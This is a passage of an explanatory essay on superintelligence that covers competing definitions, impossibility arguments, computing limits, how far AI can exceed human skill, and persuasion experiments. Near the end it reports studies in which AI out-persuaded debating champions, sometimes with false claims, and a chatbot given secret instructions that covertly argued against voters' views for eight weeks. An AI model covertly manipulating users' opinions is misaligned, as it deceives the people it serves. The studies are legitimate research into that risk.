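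The choice of definition could matter a great deal, since a law that restricted "superintelligence" in the order's sense would restrict spam filters. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, instead define it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to AGI. According to Giella, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, expects Congress to reserve the term for language models that have reached or nearly reached a "high bar". California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Wiley warns that companies could face complications if federal terms differ from those in state laws and industry standards.

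The table applies the three requirements to each use of the word.

| Definition | Stated target | Test | Progress or drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Beats the smartest people, even when they have AI's help | No: tasks and type of help unspecified | Perplexity, on which people lost long ago |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | Helps each user reach their goals | No | Any popular assistant would seem to be progress |
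| Microsoft | Very advanced AI that always serves people | Only within a field such as diagnosis | Only within a field |
| Executive order | Any AI, as the law already defines it | Yes, and old software passes | Nothing left to reach |

### Safety tests for a system with no stated purpose

Engineers normally decide what a product is for before they judge whether it is safe. The maker of a lift states the maximum load, tests the cables well beyond it and tells the building's owner not to exceed it. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that nobody can do this for AGI. A system that is supposed to do everything has no normal operating conditions, so its developers cannot say which conditions to test. The objection applies at least as strongly to superintelligence. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined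 tasks instead of AGI, because researchers can develop safety procedures for such systems.

Developers can still run useful tests of a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it will help someone make a biological weapon. But the tests will cover only a tiny part of what people later ask the system to do. Another response is to approve general systems one use at a time. Societies already do this with people, who have no stated purpose either. A surgeon must pass examinations in surgery, and these don't qualify her to fly an airliner. This approach works if the system stays within its approved uses, so it is much less reassuring to someone who fears that a very capable system would act outside them.

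Gebru and Torres give a strong reason not to build such a system, but no reason to expect companies to fail at building one, because companies can build things that nobody knows how to test. The objection also doesn't depend on anyone reaching AGI or superintelligence. The language models of 2026 already lack a defined purpose, since people use the same model for legal advice, companionship and programming.

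### AGI as the field's guiding goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, that the goal is bad for the research itself. One of the six traps they describe is that researchers who all use the term "AGI" may assume they share an aim, and so never discuss which aims are worth having. Another is that a vague target makes poor experiments harder to recognise. A third, which they call "generality debt", is that developers who promise generality can put off deciding what their system is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to pursue many specific goals, and a wider range of people to help choose them.

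Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, shows that researchers who use the same term agree little on its meaning. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades systems by how well they perform and across how many tasks. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system's mental abilities with those of an educated adult. The computer scientist François Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and ignores the skills it already has. Aguilera Briones calls these three different quantities rather than three estimates of the same one.

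Aguilera Briones then tested a common claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under three other families, and the economic family could not settle it without evidence on whether AI was replacing workers. The exercise is weak evidence about how today's models would do, because it used sources from 2024 and 2025 and Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions. But it shows that people can accept the same facts about a system and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is AGI. Aguilera Briones doubts that better systems will end the argument, because "intelligent" is partly a term of praise and people disagree about what deserves it.

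They may agree more easily about extreme cases. A machine that far outdid every person at every task that matters, and also learned new tasks faster, would satisfy all five families of definitions once it had taken over enough paid work. Before then, when legislators have to decide whether to act, a system could meet some of the definitions and not others.

Researchers can reply that superintelligence can guide their work even if they never reach it, as the north star guided sailors. "Levels of AGI" takes a similar view. As Fletcher and Khan explain, it treats AGI as a path rather than a single threshold.

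This reply works as long as people agree on which direction counts as progress. Everyone would agree that a model that beats its predecessor at every task that matters is progress. If the new model programs better but makes up more false facts, someone has to decide how much each change matters, and the word "superintelligence" doesn't help them decide. A law also needs a definite threshold, which a direction doesn't provide. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold by the amount of computation used in training. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This amount is a rough guide to ability, but a company can work out whether its model exceeds the threshold.

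### Putting a number on AGI

A test is the most direct answer to the charge of vagueness. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their test covers ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. These include reasoning, mathematics, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories. Each ability is worth ten points, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57 per cent. Both models are old as of December 2026, so their scores are now more useful for understanding the method than for judging the state of AI.

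This definition meets all three requirements. The total can mislead, so the ten separate scores are worth checking, especially for anyone who dislikes the equal weights. GPT-5 got no points for storing long-term memories. A system that scored zero there and full marks elsewhere would reach 90 per cent. That sounds close to an educated adult, but an adult who could form no lasting memories would struggle to keep most jobs.

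Fletcher and Khan describe a test based on work, which Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers. An AI agent passes if it does a job and the employer decides to hire it without knowing that it is an AI. Once AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money, Mann would say that "transformative AI" has arrived. The share of jobs passed also measures progress.

Neither test extends easily to superintelligence, because both are designed to detect when AI has caught up with people. On the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use, a program that could prove theorems beyond every living mathematician would still get at most ten points for mathematics. The employer in Mann's test would hire a merely competent applicant as well as a brilliant one.

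### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) want to replace AGI with a different goal. They say a definition should be feasible and consistent, and should let people measure progress towards it. All seven AGI definitions in their table fail at least one of these tests. Four are inconsistent because they use the word "general" for something narrower, usually human ability, and humans are not general. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but he plays badly compared with an ordinary computer program.

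That complaint doesn't apply to superintelligence, because the word doesn't imply complete generality. Their argument about feasibility is also limited, since it relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method works best on every problem. Like Leike and Hutter's proof, the theorem leaves open whether a machine could outdo people at the tasks that matter. Their demand for a measure of progress is more serious, and the companies' definitions of superintelligence mostly fail to meet it.

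Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. This measure has an advantage over a fixed list of tests, because an examiner can invent a task the system has never seen and time how long the system takes to learn it.

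However, the proposal has some of the faults that Goldfeder and colleagues find in other definitions. They reject OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", because the list of tasks to check would keep growing. Their own proposal covers "any task humans can do", which is a longer list. Measuring speed of learning also brings back the problem of how to weight different tasks, because one system may learn accounting faster and another surgery. They also leave "utility" undefined and say that others can debate it.

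Their target is also close to superintelligence. A system that could quickly learn to beat people at any human task would soon satisfy Bostrom's definition, provided it beat them by enough. They expect to reach this target with specialised systems, and think it very unlikely that one AI will be the best at folding both proteins and laundry. But they note that some current models get their breadth by sending each query to a specialised part of the same model. If a collection of specialists outperforms people at everything, it makes little practical difference whether engineers call it one system or many.

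### Who gains from a vague goal

Goldfeder's co-author Yann LeCun has spent years promoting systems that learn an internal model of the world, and their paper concludes that the new goal points towards such systems. This shows that definitions can favour the people who write them, though it doesn't make the goal a bad one. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever defines AGI decides when someone can announce its arrival, which can move share prices and trigger or delay regulation.

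Critics of the companies go further and say that the companies benefit from leaving the goal vague. O'Sullivan thinks the story of superintelligence strengthens the firms that tell it. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests how vagueness could help them. A promise to transform civilisation at some unstated date can't visibly fail the way a narrowly defined product such as insulin can, so it can keep attracting investment despite repeated disappointments. This is plausible, but it is a theory drawn from what industry figures have said and written. Showing that vagueness brings in more money would require comparing companies that have vague goals with companies that have precise ones.

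The best evidence that definitions have financial consequences is a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. According to leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan discuss, the companies agreed that OpenAI could not declare AGI until it had generated $100 billion in profits. Microsoft stood to lose its rights to OpenAI's work once OpenAI declared AGI, so both companies had a financial interest in when the label applied. Fletcher and Khan suspect that such a clause rewards delay and ambiguity. But it also shows that the companies could write down a threshold when they needed one, and that accountants could check most of it, although it had almost nothing to do with intelligence.

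Fletcher and Khan also notice that Altman now prefers to talk about superintelligence instead of AGI. They argue that a more distant goal lets sellers present each improvement as a step toward it while putting off questions about liability and redress. A more innocent explanation is that companies start talking about the next milestone when they think they are about to pass the current one. Both explanations may be true, and the companies could succeed or fail in either case. British railway companies made inflated promises in the 1840s that lost investors fortunes, but they still built thousands of miles of track.

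## Arguments that no machine could reach it

Some critics think the companies trying to build superintelligence must fail because logic or mathematics rules it out. Most of their arguments are about AGI, meaning machines that merely match people. If no machine can match people, none can greatly exceed them at virtually everything that matters, so a sound argument that AGI is impossible would also show that superintelligence is impossible.

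### Gödel's theorem

The oldest of these arguments relies on a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel about formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, all precise enough for a computer to check each step of a proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system that can do simple arithmetic, there is a true statement about whole numbers that the system cannot prove.

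Gödel encoded proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about what a system proves. For any formal system F that can do arithmetic, he could then write a statement G that is true if and only if F cannot prove it. If F proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which amounts to proving that G is false, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G, so G is true. Adding G to the axioms doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged system has an unprovable truth of its own.

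In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas used the theorem to argue that minds are essentially different from machines. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes his key step, that any consistent machine capable of simple arithmetic has a formula it is "incapable of producing as being true". The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in several books from 1989 onwards. It has three premises:

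1. A machine that proves theorems is equivalent to some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot prove its own G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.

If all three hold, the mathematician can do something that the machine can't, whichever machine we choose.

But nobody can see that G is true without knowing that F is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this too. A mathematician may have good reasons to trust a system with a short list of axioms. But a program that could do everything a mathematician does might contain billions of numbers that nobody understands, and nobody could tell by looking at it whether it would ever contradict itself.

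Penrose tried to close this gap by having the mathematician suppose that she herself is F. She trusts her own methods, so she concludes that F is consistent and that G is true, which F could not have done. This requires that her methods be sound and that she be able to find out what they are. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) quotes Penrose's view that mathematicians' procedures "ought all to be knowable". The philosopher Paul Benacerraf had already pointed out in 1967 that Lucas's reasoning leaves open the possibility that people are machines that cannot discover which machines they are.

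No one knows that people are consistent, either. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a system for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Mathematicians make mistakes and withdraw the ones they notice, and a machine could work the same way. Gödel's theorem doesn't limit what an inconsistent system can prove. Alan Turing gave this reply before Lucas published. In a passage quoted in *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009), he observed that the argument works only if the machine must never make errors, and that "this is not a requirement for intelligence".

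A person can face a similar limit. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered a sentence stating that Lucas could not consistently assert it. Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but that doesn't make their minds superior to Lucas's.

*Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) objects that the argument covers only part of what mathematicians do. They choose which assumptions to start from and then prove what follows. Choosing assumptions is fallible and follows no precise set of rules, and the theorem does not rule out a machine doing it too.

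*The Code of Mathematics* (2018) explains that Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every machine or some problems in arithmetic are absolutely unsolvable. He hoped the first was true but did not claim to have proved it. Someone who thinks human reasoning is a kind of computation can accept the second, that some truths will always be out of reach for people and machines alike.

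Penrose also conjectured that the brain uses quantum mechanics to do things that ordinary computation cannot. If he is right, a conventional computer might never match a brain, but engineers could try to build a machine that uses the same physics.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would show very little about superintelligence. A program could fail to prove its own G and still beat every mathematician at every problem mathematicians care about. Today's AI systems are programs, so any limits Gödel's theorem places on programs apply to them, yet they solved open mathematical problems in 2026.

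A more recent theorem has the same weakness. The computer scientists Panigrahy and Sharan consider an AI that never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and whose users assume that it is accurate. They prove that such a system cannot solve some problems that a person can easily and provably solve, so it cannot match people at every task. Under their definition, a system lacks human-level reasoning if there is even one such problem, but superintelligence requires superiority only at virtually all tasks that matter. The result also doesn't apply to a system that is sometimes wrong, as people are.

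### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend an argument they first made at length in a 2022 book. They don't think the mind is a ghost in the machine, and they describe themselves as strict materialists. Their argument has three main steps:

1. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only by running an adequate mathematical model of it.
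2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings, and nobody can construct an adequate model of such a system.
3. The only way to build a machine as intelligent as a person is to reproduce the system that makes people intelligent.

They conclude that AGI is impossible, and superintelligence with it.

They call a system "complex" if it evolves, constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts, and has no fixed set of possible states. A jet engine, with its thousands of parts, is complicated but not complex in this sense, and engineers can write equations for it. The property they emphasise most is non-ergodicity. In a non-ergodic process, the average from watching one case can differ from the average across many cases at once, however long the one case is watched.

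Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. If four players start with £100 each and get the four possible sequences of results over two rounds, the one who wins twice ends with £225, the two who win once have £90 each, and the one who loses twice has £36. Their average wealth has risen to £110.25, a gain of 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins half the time loses about 5 per cent a round, and in the long run almost every player goes broke.

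This matters for AI because a learning program usually relies on new data resembling its training data. If human life keeps producing situations unlike any in the past, good results in training don't guarantee good results later. Landgrebe and Smith are right about this, but a program may still work without a guarantee. People also learn, without a guarantee, from a past that differs from the future. The gamble shows that a non-ergodic process can still be described mathematically, since two lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith accept that real complex systems are much harder, so their case depends on that extra difficulty.

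In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a detailed reply to the book, Rapaport (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "cannot". It can mean that mathematicians have no method for modelling complex systems today, or that no such method is possible. Landgrebe and Smith need the stronger claim, but much of their evidence supports only the weaker one. They write, for instance, that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model". They argue that a new type would require a revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and they appeal to the authority of leading physicists who, they say, have ruled such a revolution out. Rapaport finds no proof in the book comparable to Turing's proof that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

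The claim that builders must reproduce the human system is weaker still. Rapaport points out that AI researchers usually want a machine that gets similar results, however it works inside. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Evolution produced human brains without a model of anything, and today's AI developers don't write equations for the brain either. They choose a network and a training method, and training finds settings that work.

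Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that a machine can emulate the mind only partially, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. This comparison helps their critics, because imperfect forecasts are still far better than what anyone could produce by looking at the sky. People also get by with very incomplete pictures of the world, and Rapaport argues that they have to, because a mind that tried to take in everything would be unable to act. A superintelligence's models could therefore also be partial, as long as they were better than ours.

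Language is a test of the argument. Rapaport quotes the book's claim that nobody could "even begin to collect" the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation taken as a whole. OpenAI released ChatGPT the year the book came out, and Rapaport says it arguably does respond appropriately, although he denies that it understands anything. Landgrebe and Smith also deny that machines can have consciousness or a will, and they may be right, but a superintelligence does not need either.

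A 2026 paper argues that impressive test results are often misleading. It cites an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from a well-known programming test. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems and signs that models had seen some of the answers in training. This is a good reason to distrust that test, but some of the flawed problems rejected correct solutions, which made the models look worse than they were. Memorised answers also can't explain how AI systems proved theorems in 2026 that nobody had proved before.

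Landgrebe and Smith fairly point out that a theorem their opponents often cite doesn't show that training can produce intelligent behaviour. Mathematicians proved decades ago that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, within a bounded range of inputs, as closely as desired. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can produce it, but training may not find that network. Intelligent behaviour also may not be a single stable function at all.

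### A proof that learning from people is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant that thinking is a form of computation and that some possible program would behave like a human. But they claim that finding such a program by learning from human data is too hard to happen in practice. They say that any system engineers build in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, and they call such systems decoys.

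They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them, without errors or bias. She can use any method of machine learning, including methods nobody has invented yet. Her program only has to fit within a certain amount of memory and do slightly better than chance:

$$p \ge c + \epsilon(n)$$

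- $n$ is the number of bits needed to describe a situation.
- $p$ is the probability that her program, given a new situation from the same source as her examples, does something that a person might do in it.
- $c$ is the success rate of a program that picks at random: the number of human-like behaviours in a situation divided by the number of possible ones.
- $\epsilon(n)$ is the margin over chance. It may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of $n$.

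If two of ten possible behaviours are human-like, a program that picks at random succeeds 20 per cent of the time. When situations are $n = 100$ bits long and the program must beat chance by $1/n$, Dr Ingenia's program needs to succeed 21 per cent of the time. She needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

By the theorem, no tractable method can solve her problem. A method is tractable if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. For 100-bit situations, a method that takes $n^2$ steps needs 10,000 of them. One that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$, which would take a computer performing a billion steps a second 40 trillion years.

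The proof works by contradiction and uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and is guaranteed that either some small, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable, given standard assumptions in computer science.

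Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, test the resulting program on new strings, and repeat this several times. If the best program beat chance, the answer to the puzzle would be "perfect"; otherwise it would be "chance". That would solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so her fast method cannot exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the proof. The puzzle's strings can come from almost any source that a computer can sample efficiently, so the proof rules out only a method that can learn from every such source. Dr Ingenia needs a method that can learn from one source, human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. For example, chess players make legal moves, and writers mostly follow grammar.

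Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. The mathematical steps stay the same, so the proof would also show that no practical method can learn to label those photographs, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

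Van Rooij and colleagues argue that Dr Ingenia's ideal conditions make her task easier than any real engineer's, so the real task must be at least as hard. Perfect data make her task easier, but requiring her method to work on every source of data makes it much harder, and they don't show that the first change offsets the second. Their proof shows that every fast learning method fails on some source of data, which computer scientists already knew. Well-encrypted messages are one such source, because they look random without the key, but nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles them.

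Evidence from actual human data suggests that human behaviour can be learned. Writing is a human behaviour, and Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models predict the next piece of text better than people do, and far better than chance. Children also learn to behave like the people around them in a few years. Their brains are suited to the task from birth, which supports Guerzhoy's view that a learner with the right built-in tendencies can succeed where a general-purpose search would fail.

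The proof may be repairable. People can follow complicated procedures with pen and paper, so some of their behaviour might be as hard to learn as encrypted text. Guerzhoy replies that a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that the unlearnable part matters. Nobody could learn to predict messages in a secret code, for instance, but a machine can be intelligent without doing that. He doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is achievable, and he notes that nobody knows whether human behaviour as a whole is easy or hard to learn.

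A repaired theorem also wouldn't rule out superintelligence in general, because it would apply only to machines that learn to imitate people. AlphaZero learned its board games by playing against itself, without studying human games or having to play like a person.

### An argument from being human

In *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, Pereira (2017) reasons from the fact that we are human and doesn't identify any obstacle to building superintelligence. "Anthropic" here means treating one's own existence as evidence and is unrelated to the company.

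Pereira borrows an example from the philosopher John Leslie, in which an experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and five thousand in a later one. If you have an emerald and don't know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one, because most people with emeralds live in it. Pereira applies this reasoning to minds. If conscious superintelligences ever exist, they will probably be numerous and have far more experience than we do, so most of the experience in history will be theirs. A random sample of all experience would then probably come from a superintelligence. Our experience is human, so Pereira infers that superintelligences probably won't dominate, and that we are therefore less likely to create any.

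Pereira's argument depends on treating our experience as a random sample, weighted by how much consciousness each mind has. He needs the weights because animals greatly outnumber people, so without weighting it would already be surprising that we are human. But nobody can measure how much consciousness a mind has, and philosophers disagree about whether we should reason as random samples at all. The argument also doesn't apply if superintelligent machines have no experiences. Pereira says that it only makes superintelligence less likely, and that superintelligence might never be built because humanity destroys itself first.

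### The existence argument

The main argument that superintelligence is possible starts from human brains, which are physical objects that think. No law of physics, then, forbids arranging matter in a way that produces human-level intelligence. Brains are also a reason to doubt Landgrebe and Smith's comparison of AGI to a perpetual motion machine, since more than eight billion human brains exist and nobody has ever found a perpetual motion machine in nature.

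Getting from there to superintelligence also requires that an artificial device can do what a brain does, and that the human brain isn't close to the best that physics allows. The second premise is very plausible. The brain had to run on food and fit through a birth canal, and evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for skill at physics. Nerve impulses travel at no more than about 120 metres a second, while signals in electronics travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. If a device could work like a brain, a faster version would be a speed superintelligence, and many copies might be a collective one.

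The premise that an artificial device can do what a brain does is more controversial. Landgrebe and Smith discuss a version that relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which says that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. By this argument, the brain is such a system, so a computer, perhaps a quantum one, could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the principle is a conjecture. They add that a simulation would need the starting state of about $10^{26}$ interacting particles, which nobody can measure, and that even a perfect simulation of one brain couldn't predict an open environment.

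The last point is not an objection to a machine as able as a person, since a person can't predict an open environment either. Measuring $10^{26}$ particles is difficult, but that is an obstacle only to copying a particular brain. Landgrebe and Smith write that they do not claim a complex system's behaviour is "uncomputable once known". They leave open whether a suitable program exists, and deny only that anyone can obtain it.

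The existence argument doesn't depend on simulation. If brains turned out to use some process that no digital computer can reproduce, engineers could in principle build devices that use that process, or build them from living nerve cells. To show that no artificial device could match a brain, a critic would have to explain why only natural growth can arrange matter in the right way, and none of the arguments above does that.

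### How much computation 20 watts allows

Physics also limits how much any computer can do with a given amount of energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which depends only on the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the minimum is:

$$E = k_B T \ln 2 \approx (1.38 \times 10^{-23}) \times 310 \times 0.693 \approx 3.0 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules}$$

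Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and $T$ is the temperature. A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. Dividing this by the energy per bit gives about $7 \times 10^{21}$ erasures a second, the most any device could perform with that power at that temperature.

Estimates of how much computing the brain actually does are much lower, though very uncertain. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods of estimating it in a 2020 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He thought $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second were more likely than not to be enough to match the brain at its tasks, and gave a plausible range of roughly $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$.

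Comparing the figures requires converting arithmetic operations to bit erasures. Suppose, generously, that each operation erases 1,000 bits. Carlsmith's central figure then corresponds to $10^{18}$ erasures a second, and the physical limit at 20 watts is about 7,000 times higher. At the top of his range, the limit is still about 70 times higher. A machine also needn't run on the brain's 20 watts, and a 100-megawatt data centre draws five million times as much. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy per erasure, is also lower at lower temperatures. It doesn't apply to steps that erase nothing, although engineers are far from building practical computers that use only such steps.

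These figures show that the energy that computing requires doesn't limit machines to anywhere near the human level. They don't measure intelligence, because a computer can waste any number of operations. If Carlsmith's central estimate is roughly right, the raw computing power is already available. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip announced in 2022, can perform about $10^{15}$ low-precision operations a second on 700 watts, as much power as 35 brains use.

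Nobody knows how to make one of those chips do everything a person can do. Carlsmith's estimate assumes the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. Evolution produced a design that works, but it took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals, and nobody knows how much of that process engineers can skip. The Sun likewise shows that nuclear fusion can release energy, but after more than seventy years of research no power station runs on it. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. So someone can accept the existence argument and still doubt that people will ever build a superintelligence, perhaps because they think key inventions are missing.

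## How far abilities can exceed the human level

Machines might become better than people at a task, but only slightly. A task's headroom is the gap between the best human performance on it and the best performance possible. A superintelligence has to be far better than people at nearly every task that matters, so it can exist only if most of those tasks have plenty of headroom.

Noughts and crosses has none, since a careful person already plays it perfectly. Chess has a lot. The difference between two chess ratings predicts the share of the points that the weaker player will win, with a draw counting as half a point:

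$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of rating points by which the stronger player leads. Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882 in 2014, the highest rating any person has had. Stockfish, a free chess program, has a rating of about 3,650. That is a lead of 768 points, at which the formula predicts that Carlsen at his best would score about 1.2 per cent, equivalent to two draws and 82 losses in 84 games. The comparison is rough, because chess programs earn their ratings by playing each other. The lead is also only a minimum for how far chess ability can exceed the human level, since nobody knows how much better than Stockfish a perfect player would be. In 1950 nobody could have known that it was possible to play so much better than the grandmasters.

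Weather forecasts could still improve, but chaos limits how far ahead they can be useful. If two atmospheres differ by even an unmeasurably small amount, the difference grows until their weather is unrelated. If errors double every two days, halving the error in the first measurements makes a forecast last only two days longer. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that even this is too optimistic, because errors about small things, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors about whole storms. Each improvement in measurement therefore gains less time than the one before. The usual estimate of the limit is about two weeks, and good forecasts are already useful for about ten days. A superintelligence might add a few days, but it couldn't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next summer.

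### The case for little headroom

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few real-world tasks are like chess. They think the main human limitation is speed, which is irrelevant in most areas. Where speed matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and stay in charge of the rest. In many other tasks, they say, most of the remaining error comes from chance, and people are already close to the limit.

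Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that later results could contradict. The first is that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their predictions are imprecise, because they haven't specified how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as impatience.

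They argue that AI will be far easier to control if, as they expect, it never becomes much more capable than people who have AI to help them.

### AI against debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

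The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals themselves. The researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each kind of persuader moved opinion relative to the comparison group.

| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
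| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | Instructions to use information | About 10 |
| AI without those limits | Instructions to use information | About 13 |

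The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average.

The AI's advantage came from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write short messages at a human pace, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

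This counts against the view that speed rarely matters. The debaters may well have been close to the best that anyone can do with fifty words every minute and a half, but a machine can write faster. Bostrom's speed superintelligence would have this kind of advantage. The experiment doesn't show whether a cleverer machine would also choose better words.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

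These results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion as they worded it. People give up nothing by changing an opinion on a survey. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. The human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared text, so they lacked even simple tools. But the results weaken the broader claim that skilled people are close to the limit of persuasion, at least in typed conversations between strangers.

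The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A follow-up about four and a half months after the charity experiment found no lasting effect on donations from either the AI or the human persuaders.

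### Persuasion in everyday use

Skill at winning arguments gives an AI little influence if nobody wants to argue with it. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. After giving people four weeks to get used to the chatbot, they randomly assigned some participants to a version with secret instructions. For eight weeks, this version argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version throughout, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

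The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion had an estimated effect of 1 percentage point, too small to tell apart from zero, and the open conversation had an estimated effect of 21 points.

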